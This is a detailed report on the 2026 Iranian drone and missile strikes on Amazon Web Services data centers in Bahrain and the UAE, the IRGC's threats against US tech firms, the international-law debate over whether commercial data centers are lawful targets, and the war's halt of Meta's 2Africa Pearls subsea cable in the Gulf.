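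Amazon confirmed the disruption to the news agency AFP the next day, again without identifying the site or describing any damage, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). Neither agency reported an Iranian claim of responsibility. Amazon attributed the disruption to drones but did not confirm a hit on one of its buildings, though some later accounts describe the event as a second strike on the data center.

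### The lists of companies

Earlier in March, Iran had announced that it would target American and Israeli economic interests in the Gulf, including banks. Tasnim, another news agency linked to the IRGC, then published a list of possible targets on Telegram. According to Arab News, the list included the Gulf offices of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Belshaw's *US Big Tech infrastructure as "legitimate targets"* cites an Al Jazeera account that named Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle. The stated reason was the companies' links to Israel and the military use of their technology. The two accounts probably name different parts of one longer list. An office on such a list is usually in a different building from the company's servers.

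The IRGC made a more specific threat on Tuesday 31 March. It named 18 companies, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*:

- **Computing, software and AI:** Apple, Cisco, Dell, G42, Google, HP, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Palantir and Spire Solution
- **Other industries:** Boeing, GE, JP Morgan and Tesla

Quartz described all 18 companies on the list as American, but one of them, G42, is the Emirati company building the Abu Dhabi AI campus. The list also included Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, three of G42's American partners in Stargate UAE, and Palantir, which built the targeting system. It omitted OpenAI, the best-known partner in Stargate UAE, and Anthropic, whose model was reportedly part of the targeting system.

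The IRGC said that American communications and AI companies were "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets". It meant the American and Israeli killings of Iranian leaders, which had begun on the first day of the war with that of Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. The IRGC said more Iranians had died in such attacks that day. Fars had given a different reason for the March strikes. Reports about Maven made it plausible that AI software had helped choose targets in Iran, but they did not connect most of the 18 companies to any killing.

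The threat was to take effect at 8 p.m. Tehran time (7:30 p.m. in Bahrain) on Wednesday 1 April. Novara Media's *Iran Threatens to Strike Google and Other US Tech Firms* quotes the threat as saying that from then on, companies "must expect the destruction of their related units" for every assassination in Iran. Quartz's version was broader, saying that "an American company will be destroyed" for each assassination. The fuller translations suggest that the IRGC was threatening individual facilities. It told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces at once and anyone living within 1 km to evacuate.

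Amazon was not among the 18 companies named in the warning. Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) included it, perhaps because Amazon had been on Tasnim's earlier list or because the next reported strike was on an Amazon facility.

### The strike of 1 April

On 1 April, Bahrain's interior ministry said civil defense crews were putting out a fire at "a facility of a company" after an Iranian attack. It did not name the company or describe the damage, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. The Financial Times linked the fire to Amazon, citing one person familiar with the situation (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike.

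Business Today, also citing the Financial Times, reported that the strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's main telecommunications company, which runs AWS systems in the country. The building may have belonged to Batelco and held Amazon's equipment, which could explain why the ministry did not mention Amazon. In that case, a strike on an AWS site could also damage equipment that Batelco used for other customers.

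The IRGC claimed the attack the next day on its news site, Sepah News. It said it had "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's cloud center in Bahrain in retaliation for assassinations, and that this was one of several attacks on seven American- and Israeli-linked sites, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. The claim does not establish that the other six sites were damaged, and Bahrain's statement confirmed only one fire, at one company.

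*Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that the IRGC called the Bahrain attack its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms in the region. But a month earlier, Fars had claimed deliberate attacks on Amazon and Microsoft. The IRGC may have meant its first attack since its 31 March warning, in which case it began with a company that was not on its list. If it meant the first of the war, its statement contradicted Fars and gave some support to the view that the March strikes were not part of a campaign against technology companies.

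On 3 April, *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones "Hard Down" in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quoted an internal Amazon memo suggesting that the company had not lost all its capacity in the Gulf. According to the memo, each of the two Gulf regions had one zone that was "hard down" and another that was "impaired but functioning". Amazon expected the "hard down" zones to be unavailable "for an extended period" and had no date for a return to normal.

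The memo also told Amazon's own teams to free machines for customers by cutting their use of both regions to the minimum needed to help customers leave. It showed that by early April Amazon was keeping the Gulf regions running mainly so that workloads could be moved out, four weeks before it publicly told customers that repairs would take several months.

### When Bahrain lost its second zone

AWS and its customers appear to disagree about when the second Bahrain zone failed. AWS said in its September notice that the zone was disrupted in April, after which the whole region became unavailable. But Alkira recorded trouble in a second zone on 23 March, in a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), and Kong and MongoDB reported new problems in Bahrain that week.

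Most likely, drone activity impaired the second zone on 23 March and AWS lost it completely in April. The memo supports this, since it describes one zone as down and another as damaged but still working. Customers' experience also supports it, since SadaPay had recovered by 27 March and Kong did not tell its customers to leave Bahrain until 2 April, the day after the reported strike on Batelco. AWS probably dated the loss from the zone's final failure, and Alkira from the first trouble.

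It is still unclear what finally disabled the zone, because the memo's date is not public, only the date on which Kantrowitz quoted it. If the 1 April strike disabled it, the memo must date from before the strike or before its full effect was clear, because otherwise it would have described two Bahrain zones as "hard down". If the memo dates from after that, another attack or a failure of damaged equipment disabled the zone later in April.

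It is also unclear whether the zone that had trouble on 23 March is the one that failed in April. Alkira called the zones AZ0 and AZ1 instead of using AWS's codes, and the passages Kantrowitz quoted do not identify them. AWS's public notices do not resolve this, because AWS posted none between 3 March and 30 April.

The memo matches AWS's later account of the UAE more closely. The UAE zone that was "hard down" was probably zone 2, whose data AWS later gave up trying to recover, and the one that was "impaired but functioning" was probably zone 3. Kantrowitz also wrote that Amazon's UAE facilities had taken multiple hits. AWS has publicly confirmed two hits there, both at the start of March.

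### The ceasefire and the attacks in July

The ceasefire of 8 April came a week after the IRGC's deadline, and a truce was still in force when AWS posted its notices on 30 April, according to Tom's Hardware. The IRGC had tied its threat to further assassinations, so the decrease in American and Israeli strikes also gave it fewer occasions to carry out the threat.

Attacks on Amazon resumed in July. President Trump had declared the ceasefire "over", and by 21 July the United States had bombed Iran for ten nights in a row, according to *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026). That day the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Amazon and the Bahraini and US governments had not commented when Aaj News reported the claim in *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026).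 On 24 July the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's remaining data-center building there, according to the Russian state outlet RT in *В КСИР заявили об уничтожении здания дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне* (2026).

These claims have better outside support than the one in April. According to ICT Business, the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project, a non-profit that records attacks, listed two strikes on a data center in Askar, on 18 and 21 July, and one on a data center in Zallaq on 24 July. Batelco runs the Askar site, which holds AWS equipment. Tasnim published detailed satellite images of damage at both sites.

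Bloomberg checked the Iranian images against independent ones from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites and also found damage at both sites. The locations and apparent timing of the damage matched the Iranian images, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. The Sentinel-2 images were too coarse to show how bad the damage was, so they support Iran's claim to have hit the buildings but not its claim to have destroyed them. Amazon again declined to comment. Its Bahrain region had already been unavailable for months.

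Iranian state media gave yet another reason for the 21 July attack, presenting it as a response to an American strike on a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. Alongside the satellite images, the IRGC again accused Amazon of supporting US military operations. Since March it had variously justified attacks on Amazon as a way to learn what the sites did, and as revenge for assassinations or for a bombed power plant. Iran may have repeatedly attacked Amazon's sites in Bahrain mainly because they were American, well known and within easy range.

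It is less clear whether Iran also renewed its threats against the other technology companies. The July statements concerned Amazon, and press accounts of them mention no new list of companies or new deadline.

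## Whether a commercial data center is a lawful target

Two separate bodies of law apply to the strikes. The UN Charter governs whether Iran could use force on the territory of the UAE and Bahrain. The law of armed conflict governs what it could attack once fighting had begun, and it applies equally to an aggressor and to a state lawfully defending itself. An aggressor that hits an enemy tank, for example, violates the Charter but not the law of armed conflict.

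### Force on Emirati and Bahraini territory

The UN Charter bans force against other states but allows self-defense after an armed attack. Five legal experts told Middle East Eye that Iran had a right to defend itself against the United States and Israel, but they disagreed about whether that right extended to targets in the Gulf states (*Is the UK's intervention in Iran war legal?*, 2026).

On 28 February, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the UN that Iran would treat all bases, facilities and assets of "hostile forces" in the region as legitimate targets, according to Arab News' *Iran FM tells UN all military bases of ‘hostile forces’ legitimate targets* (2026). Iran's UN ambassador gave a fuller argument in a letter printed in Eghtesad Online's *Iran’s defensive op. target only origin of aggression* (2026). He cited the UN's 1974 Definition of Aggression, under which a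 state commits aggression if it lets another state use its territory to attack a third. He wrote that Iran struck only the sources of aggression and things "used in support of such acts". Iran (2026) also told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons that its operations had been "solely" against American bases, facilities and military assets. A commercial data center fits that description only if it was supporting the attacks on Iran.

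Redaelli and Bultrini (2026), in *Gulf States and Iran*, made Iran's rights depend on what the host state and the American forces there had done:

- If a host state kept its territory out of the war, Iran could not use force there.
- If American forces used its bases only for support, such as transit and fuel, the host might share responsibility for the attack on Iran. Iran could demand compensation or suspend treaty obligations, but it could not use force against the host.
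- If American forces launched attacks from a base, Iran could strike that base.
- If the host's own forces took part in attacks, Iran could defend itself against the host as well.

Gulf governments insisted that no attack on Iran had been launched from bases on their territory. Just Security's *Aggression by the United States and Israel, Misdirected Self-Defense by Iran* (2026) largely accepts this and concludes that Iran's strikes in the Gulf appear to violate the UN Charter. Redaelli and Bultrini were less sure, and described the Gulf states as forward operating hubs for the American campaign, although public information did not always show where each strike was launched.

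Some scholars took a broader view of what Iran could lawfully strike. Ben Saul of the University of Sydney told Middle East Eye that Iran could strike American bases in the Gulf even if they had played no part in the attack. Anthony (2026), in *Attacking Foreign Bases in Self-Defence*, argued that host states give up so much control over foreign bases that a strike on one may be partly or mainly an attack on the United States. Both arguments concern bases, whereas AWS is a private company that runs its buildings under Emirati and Bahraini law. American ownership does not make those buildings part of the American armed forces.

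Iran's past arguments also count against it. In 1993, in a case about American attacks on its oil platforms, Iran told the International Court of Justice that striking an aggressor's distant bases would be illegitimate because it would be "directed at the wrong target". In its 2003 judgment, the court required a state claiming self-defense to show how its target was connected to the attack. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Opinio Juris, 2026) applies that test to this war. It treats Al Dhafra Air Base and the Fifth Fleet headquarters as American military targets, but finds no theory of self-defense that covers a gas complex in Abu Dhabi or a hotel in Dubai.

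Most governments that took a position rejected Iran's claim. On 11 March the UN Security Council determined in *Resolution 2817* (2026) that Iran's attacks on the six Gulf states and Jordan breached international law. It deplored the targeting of airports, energy installations and "critical civilian infrastructure" but did not name data centers. Thirteen members voted in favor. China and Russia abstained because the text ignored the American and Israeli strikes, and Iran's ambassador called it a "blatant misuse" of the UN, according to AFP (2026). The omission of those strikes matters legally because the Council affirmed the Gulf states' right of self-defense without discussing the extent of Iran's own right.

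On the public evidence, Iran had no right to use force against the AWS sites, even if it could lawfully strike American bases nearby. Its best argument would be that a data center served the same military function as a base. Redaelli and Bultrini would allow a strike on a base if its loss would materially impede the attacks on Iran, and a data center that ran the targeting software for those attacks might meet the same test. But they warned that strikes on anything other than the military installations in use would need a "much more demanding assessment", and Iran has published nothing that would satisfy it.

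### Treaty and custom

The main written rules on targets are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (United Nations, 1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* lists the UAE as a party, and Bahrain is also a party.

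The treaty therefore did not bind Iran, but customary law did. Custom consists of rules that states generally follow because they accept them as binding. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, who analyzed the AWS strikes for Just Security, treat the Protocol's main targeting rules as custom. In their view, Iran's bombardment also started an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain. Emirati or Bahraini military use of AWS would therefore matter as much as American military use in determining whether the data centers were lawful targets.

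### What makes a building a military objective

Article 52(2) of the Protocol sets two conditions for a military objective, an object that an armed force may attack. The object must make an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that does not meet both conditions is a civilian object.

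Whether a data center is a lawful target usually depends on how the armed forces use it or plan to use it. Storing intelligence, planning operations and running military AI would all be effective contributions to military action. Klonowska and Schmitt contrast these uses with storing personnel records for the US Army Corps of Engineers' park rangers. The Pentagon's contract with Amazon is not enough to make a data center a target, because the particular building has to serve the military.

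A data center's earlier use would not decide whether it is a lawful target, according to Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard. He told The Intercept (2026) that a site like the $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana, where Anthropic partly built Claude, could be a target if it was currently training a model for military operations.

Lawyers disagree about how closely an object must be linked to the fighting to be a lawful target. The Pentagon's manual does not require the object's contribution to military action to be direct, while an International Law Association study group wanted a "proximate nexus" between the object and the fighting. A data center that ran only an army's payroll might meet the Pentagon's standard but not the study group's stricter one.

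Many data centers would be dual-use objects, meaning they serve both civilians and armed forces. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague told The Intercept that "the dominant legal view" is that military use of part of a building makes the whole building a military objective. One military customer renting a few racks could thus expose a bank and a hospital in the same building to attack, and neither would know that customer was there. The extent of the building's military use still affects whether an attack is proportionate.

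Cloud work can often move to another site within minutes, so destroying one building may achieve little. Klonowska and Schmitt think such an attack would still offer a definite advantage, but a small one. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, also holds that backup capacity elsewhere has no bearing on whether there is a definite advantage, so having a backup does not make a military data center civilian.

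However, the attacker should consider backups when weighing the military advantage of a strike against civilian harm. If a targeting system restarts in Europe ten minutes after a strike in the UAE, the delay might still save several Iranian missile launchers in the middle of an attack. The same delay to a system that only produces a weekly supply report would be worthless to Iran. An attacker who ignored the restart would overstate the advantage, because the strike only interrupted the system.

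### Proportionality

An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Under the Protocol, civilian harm means deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. It is much less clear how the rule applies to a cloud outage. The table is based on Klonowska and Schmitt's analysis.

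| Expected harm | Does the attacker have to count it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury of technicians or neighbors | Yes |
| Damage to civilian buildings nearby | Yes |
| Damage to civilian servers inside a dual-use building | Disputed |
| Illness or death because medical services fail | Yes, if foreseeable |
| People unable to use their bank accounts | Only if it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger |
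| Systems that stop working without physical damage | Unsettled |
| Loss of civilian data | Disputed |

The lawfulness of a strike on a data center could depend on whether the attacker must count damage to civilian servers. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single military objective, so an attacker doesn't have to count damage to its civilian parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must count it. If American forces had used the AWS buildings, the American interpretation would therefore have favored Iran more than the ICRC's.

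The 48-hour loss of a banking app would probably not count under the current rules, even for workers who collected their wages through it, but a long outage that left people unable to buy food would. Iran could have foreseen some risk to patients, because the UAE health ministry's plan to connect care providers through AWS was public, but it could hardly have known which building held which records.

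Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, add that data centers may run the software for water and desalination plants, and that a strike could therefore violate the ban on attacking objects indispensable to civilian survival. The Protocol's ban covers attacks made for the specific purpose of denying civilians necessities such as food and water. Nothing Iran said about the AWS sites suggests that purpose. A foreseeable failure of the water supply would still count in the proportionality assessment.

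AWS's design affects both the civilian harm and the military advantage to be expected from a strike. The company had published that its regional services should survive the loss of one zone. An Iranian planner who believed this would have expected a strike on one zone to cause little lasting trouble for civilians and little trouble for an enemy military. A strike on two zones would disrupt both more. In declarations recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, Australia and Belgium measure military advantage by the attack as a whole. If Iran relied on the same reading to claim the advantage of disabling an entire region, it would also have to count the civilian harm from a regional outage. AWS had been publicly reporting the loss of UAE zone 2 for many hours when zone 3 failed. If Iran ordered the second strike after those reports, it could have foreseen a much wider failure.

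Proportionality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect, not on what happened. Canada's declaration rules out judging commanders on information "which has subsequently come to light". The permanent data losses that AWS announced in September therefore do not prove that the March strikes were disproportionate.

### Whether data is an object

Proportionality covers damage to "civilian objects", and lawyers have argued for years about whether data can be one. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data could not. They read "object" in its ordinary sense, as something visible and tangible. A minority thought that at least some essential civilian data should qualify. Israel has taken the majority's position.

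The ICRC argues that replacing paper files with digital ones should not reduce their protection. Under the narrow reading, burning a paper land registry damages a civilian object, but erasing the digital version might not. France holds that the ban on attacking civilian objects covers civilian content such as bank and medical data. An objection is that if all data counted as civilian objects, deleting a trivial file could become an unlawful attack. States could avoid this by protecting only important data.

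The dispute over whether data is an object matters most for hacking, which can erase data without damaging anything physical. A drone strike also destroys disks and servers, which are objects under either view, but the status of data still affects how much harm the attacker has to count. For example, one $200 disk may be blank while another holds the only copy of a clinic's records. If data is not an object, the attacker counts the same damage for destroying either disk, unless losing the records would foreseeably injure patients.

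Treating data as an object is meant to protect civilian files such as clinic records, but it could also give an attacker a separate justification for striking the data center that stores them. UNIDIR asks whether military data in a shared data center could itself be a lawful military objective, which an attacker could reach by destroying part of the building.

### Checking the target and the benefit of the doubt

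An attacker must also take feasible precautions, which include verifying the target beforehand, choosing means that reduce civilian harm, and canceling the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If Iran could have disabled the military servers by hacking, or hit only the part of the building that held them, the ICRC's approach would have required it to do so. Both would have been difficult because it is hard for outsiders to tell which servers a cloud company's customers use. A drone strike that starts a fire also damages more than the chosen servers.

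Verification is the weakest part of Iran's case. According to the statement carried by Fars, the strikes were meant to identify the data centers' role. Buzatu points out in *Bombing Clouds* (2026) that an attacker may not strike a building first and find out afterwards whether it served the military. If Fars reported the reason accurately and TechRadar translated it correctly, Iran admitted to breaking this rule.

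When there is doubt about how a normally civilian object is being used, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian. The Pentagon's manual now contains a similar presumption. War always involves some doubt, however, and no treaty gives a percentage of doubt at which the presumption applies. Klonowska and Schmitt would consider the value of the target, how uncertain the attacker is and the likely harm if the attacker is wrong.

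Iran could infer little about any particular data center from the Pentagon's use of Amazon. AWS has more than 900 data centers in over 50 countries, according to Moffet and Travers. If the American military used 20 of them for the war, a number invented for this example, a data center picked at random would have about a 2% chance of being one of them. Even if a location in the Gulf made that ten times as likely, the chance would be only about 22%. The American rules that keep most military data inside the United States would lower it further. Without specific intelligence about the buildings, Iran should have presumed that they were civilian.

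Buzatu argues that an attacker often cannot learn what a data center is doing at a given moment, because cloud companies move work between sites and hide the details for security reasons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept that the providers themselves may not know. Applying the presumption strictly would therefore protect a lot of military computing. But if attackers could ignore it whenever a site was hard to check, they could bomb almost any large data center.

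Iran later described its attacks on Amazon in Bahrain as retaliation, but they must still meet these tests. The Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. It is less settled whether customary law imposes the same ban on a state outside the treaty, but a reprisal must at least be directed at the state that broke the law, and Bahrain had not killed Iran's leaders.

### The case for a violation and the case for a possible target

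Moffet and Travers judged the March strikes most harshly, calling them likely war crimes. Their strongest argument is that there is no public sign the buildings were used for military work. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Euronews (2026) that the site he was asked about was "very likely" purely civilian and that targeting it was therefore unlawful.

Armed forces rarely publish their intelligence, so Iran may have known more than it revealed. Proving a war crime also requires showing what the people who ordered the attack knew and intended. These are good reasons to be cautious about criminal guilt. They are weaker reasons to think the strikes were lawful, because Iran had a strong incentive to publish evidence against Amazon but offered only general accusations.

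Moffet and Travers also argue that a physical attack on a shared data center risks being indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not or cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or if the attacker cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Their argument is weaker if the whole building is a military objective, because a drone aimed at the building is then directed at a specific military objective. The damage to civilian servers becomes a question of proportionality, where their argument is much stronger.

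Klonowska and Schmitt, Buzatu and UNIDIR all accept that a commercial data center can become a lawful target. The best reason for this position is that a military could otherwise protect its targeting software by renting space next to a hospital's records. None of them found public evidence that the data centers Iran struck had become lawful targets. RUSI says that a data center run by a military is a lawful target, but one that a cloud company runs for civilian customers is not. This distinction does not cover a data center with both military and civilian customers.

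SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that data centers should never be lawful targets because hospitals, schools and payments depend on them so heavily that attacking them endangers the public. But it also urges governments and companies to take precautions so that data centers "do not become lawful targets", which implies that military use could make attacks on them lawful. SMEX therefore seems to be proposing a stronger rule more than describing current law.

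The same tests apply to American and Israeli attacks. According to Moffet and Travers, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March. One reportedly had links to the IRGC, according to SMEX. A link to an armed force is better evidence of military use than anything publicly known about the AWS sites, but the attackers would still have had to establish what the building was used for and consider the civilians who relied on it.

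### Keeping military computing apart

Even before an attack, states must also take feasible steps to protect civilians and civilian objects under their control from its effects, which can mean keeping military work away from them. Moffet and Travers compare a military program in a shared data center to a munitions factory in a residential area. The comparison is imperfect because cloud customers, unlike people living near a factory, cannot see who else is using their building and so may not know to move.

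Klonowska and Schmitt describe three levels of separation between military and civilian data. A state can build its own military data centers, as South Korea did. It can use a commercial provider but keep military machines in separate buildings. Amazon makes portable data centers for the Pentagon that would allow this. If a state has to share buildings with civilian customers, it can at least avoid those that hold health or banking data. Separate commercial facilities already exist on a large scale. Microsoft reserves two American cloud regions, served from Iowa and Virginia, for the Defense Department, according to The Intercept.

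The main objection is practical. Israel argues that large technology companies offer computing power that state-owned data centers could not match. The duty covers only feasible measures, and states may consider military needs when deciding what is feasible. Separation also makes the military site easier to identify and attack, which gives armed forces a reason to prefer shared facilities.

Buzatu proposes negotiations among states, companies and civil society on how the law applies to military AI in commercial clouds. Her model is the Montreux Document of 2008, a non-binding statement of states' duties when they hire private military companies. Inverarity (2026), in *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*, calls for an international legal framework to protect data centers and subsea cables. A new framework would be more useful if it required states to disclose, perhaps confidentially,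 which commercial sites they do not use for military work. It would not help much if it only repeated that civilian objects are off limits.

Civilian data centers could be marked as such. International law already provides protective signs for hospitals and cultural property, and the ICRC has been developing a digital emblem to identify the computer systems of medical and humanitarian organizations. A similar mark for commercial data centers would be harder to trust. Customers encrypt their data and can start new work in minutes, so an inspection would not establish what a server was doing the next day. The mark would be more credible on a building that accepted only listed customers, such as hospitals and civil registries, but this restriction would reduce the flexibility that helps make cloud computing cheap.

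### The facts that would decide the case

The most important missing fact is what was running in the two UAE buildings when the drones hit. If no armed force was using the buildings or planned to, they were civilian objects and deliberately attacking them was unlawful, whatever Iran thought their destruction would achieve. AWS and its government customers know part of the answer, and Iran may too, but none of them has published what they know.

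If the data centers were used for military work, the lawfulness of the strikes would also depend on what Iran knew about that work beforehand. A guess that turned out to be right would not satisfy the duty to verify. Proportionality would decide the case only if Iran had good evidence, and it would depend on how quickly the military work could resume elsewhere and how much civilian harm Iran expected.

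The drone in the March strike in Bahrain may not have been aimed at the data center. If Iran was attacking a neighboring military objective, the damage to AWS was incidental and only had to be proportionate. If air defenses knocked the drone off course, Iran may not have attacked AWS there.

By July, the AWS region in Bahrain had been unavailable for months. Equipment that was not running could hardly have been contributing to military action, so Iran would have needed evidence of a planned military use, or evidence that other operations in the same buildings, such as Batelco's, were contributing. Attacking an idle data center disrupts fewer civilian services, but it is still unlawful unless the building is a military objective.

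## The pause of Meta's Gulf subsea cable

The war also stopped work on infrastructure that Iran had not attacked. In March 2026, the contractor building 2Africa Pearls, a branch of the Meta-led 2Africa undersea internet cable, halted work in the Persian Gulf. Meta had planned to open the branch in 2026 and connect nine countries, including the UAE and Bahrain. As of early December, there was no public report that work had resumed.

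### How data leaves the Gulf

A data center can serve local customers over domestic fiber lines, but it needs international lines to sell computing to users abroad. Undersea cables carry an estimated 95% of international data traffic, according to the law firm Steptoe.

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is the only sea route into the Gulf. Cables arrive from the Arabian Sea, land first in Oman and then branch off to the Gulf states (The Maritime Executive). A cable needs a permit from each country whose waters it crosses. Because of long-standing problems with Iran, operators laid their cables close together on the Omani side of the strait. In *Navigating Hostile Waters*, a TeleGeography analysis, Mauldin (2026) wrote that all the cables pass through the strait in Omani waters. He later told CNN that two, Falcon and Gulf Bridge International, run through Iranian waters (Salem and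 Tamimi, 2026, *Iran eyes a new source of power deep beneath the Strait*). Both statements could be right if those two enter Iranian waters elsewhere in the Gulf. Gulf Bridge International does connect to Iran (The Express Tribune, 2026).

Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) reports that TeleGeography counted six working cables in the strait in November. Mauldin lists land connections from Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar to Saudi Arabia, and another from Kuwait to Iraq, so Ynet goes too far in saying that Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend entirely on the sea cables for international internet access. However, the land connections may not have room for all the traffic if the sea cables fail. The UAE is safer because most of its cables land at Fujairah, on the Gulf of Oman, outside the strait. Most Saudi cables land on the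 Red Sea.

The Red Sea, the usual route from the Gulf to Europe, has had its own war damage since 2024. It holds 17 cables, according to the telecoms publication Capacity (2026), which reported in early March that for the first time both passages were effectively closed to commercial ships. The cables kept working, but ships could not safely reach them.

Less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth passes through the Strait of Hormuz, according to TeleGeography. A researcher at the Habtoor Research Center in the UAE told CNN that an attack there could cause a "digital catastrophe" across several continents. The low share makes disruption on that scale unlikely, although the damage to Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar could be severe.

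### The 2Africa Pearls branch

With Pearls, 2Africa would be 45,000 km long, longer than Earth's circumference, according to Meta's *Connecting Africa and the World* (2025). Meta's partners are Bayobab (part of the African operator MTN), center3 (part of Saudi Arabia's stc), China Mobile International, Orange, Telecom Egypt, Vodafone and the African wholesaler WIOCC.

The consortium announced Pearls in 2021. The Tech Capital lists its landing points as Barka in Oman, Abu Dhabi and Kalba in the UAE, Doha, Manama, Kuwait, Al-Faw in Iraq, Karachi, Mumbai and a site in Saudi Arabia. Developing Telecoms' *2Africa Pearls deployment on hold as ASN cites force majeure* reports that the section linking Oman, the UAE, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Iraq runs through the Strait of Hormuz. Barka, Kalba, Karachi and Mumbai are outside the strait, so the partners could in principle open the section linking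 them first, but no such plan is public.

In November 2025 Meta announced that the core of 2Africa was complete, but the Red Sea section was still unfinished. Houthi attacks on ships and permit problems had stopped work there, according to MEA Tech Watch. Without that section, even if Pearls were finished, its traffic could reach Europe on 2Africa only by going around Africa. That route is probably more than 20,000 km long, which would mean a delay of over 100 milliseconds each way.

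Much of Pearls was already on the seabed when the war began, but the installers had not yet connected it to every landing station. The Saudi operator stc had brought it ashore in Bahrain in 2025, and it had landed in the UAE in early 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Iran war delays Meta's subsea cable plans in the Gulf*.

Alcatel Submarine Networks (ASN), a cable maker and installer owned by the French state, stopped work on the cable. It sent its customers force majeure notices, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf Times. Force majeure is a contract clause that excuses a company from its obligations while an event outside its control prevents it from meeting them. ASN's installation ship, the Ile De Batz, was stuck off Dammam in Saudi Arabia. Bloomberg cited unnamed sources, and ASN referred questions to Meta, which declined to comment. By Bloomberg's account, ASN made the decision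 to pause, although headlines attributed it to Meta.

Other evidence supports the report. In August the chief executive of Ooredoo, a Qatari telecoms group with its own Gulf cable project, told Fortune that cable-laying ships still could not get inside Hormuz (quoted in Hancock, 2026, *The Gulf's AI boom is driving the race to control the data*). In November TeleGeography still listed 2Africa among the cables under construction in the strait.

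Neither ASN nor Meta has given a date for resuming work. EnterpriseAM expected a delay even after the fighting stopped, and Steptoe expected a long one even after a peace deal, because construction in the Red Sea had been stalled since 2024. In June the UN's maritime agency got 115 of about 600 trapped ships out of the Gulf in three and a half days, then suspended the evacuation after an attack on a container ship, according to UN News (2026). It is not publicly known whether the Ile De Batz has left.

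### Laying and repairing a cable in a war zone

Before laying a cable, surveyors map the seabed and the owners obtain permits. A ship then sails slowly along the route, laying the cable behind it and burying it where anchors could damage it. Near land, smaller boats and divers pull the end ashore, and technicians connect it to the landing station. The station also powers the amplifiers that boost the light signal along the cable, so the cable can't carry data without working stations, even if nearly all of it is in place.

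Meta used 35 offshore vessels on the 2Africa cable, for a total of nearly 32 years of ship operations, and dealt with authorities in 50 jurisdictions. The cable had to cross more than 60 oil and gas pipelines. A laying ship has to follow a planned route at low speed, and the last stage brings crews close to shore, which in the Gulf would put them near ports and other possible targets.

Repairing a cable takes less time than laying one but is no safer. Engineers on land estimate where the break is by sending light down the fiber and timing the reflection. A repair ship then hooks the cable, lifts the broken ends, splices in a new piece and lowers the cable again. The ship has to stay in one place while the crew works, and Mauldin told Bloomberg that cable ships would not take that risk near active fighting.

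Work can stop without a missile hitting a ship. Shipping unions and employers designated the Gulf a high-risk area, according to the French ship registry's notice *Persian Gulf*. Such designations usually allow sailors to refuse to go. Experts told Reuters that coastal states can delay permits to enter their waters and that insurers can charge more (*Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*, The Straits Times, 2026). In June the head of the ship manager V.Group told Reuters that trapped ships would stay put without safety assurances, even if the two sides agreed to a truce (Saul, *Strain grows on shipping industry with vessels stuck inside Hormuz*).

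The UAE company e-Marine handles cable repairs in the Gulf. Mauldin found that only one of its five ships was inside the Gulf in March, so that ship would have had to repair every cable there if the strait stayed closed.

Slow repairs matter because cables often break even without an attack. The world has about 200 cable faults a year, mostly from anchors and fishing, and only about 1% are intentional. If those faults were spread evenly across 600 cables, the six in the strait would have two a year between them. Lengthening repairs from two weeks to five months would then raise the average number of those six cables out of service at any moment from 0.08 to 0.83, about an elevenfold increase.

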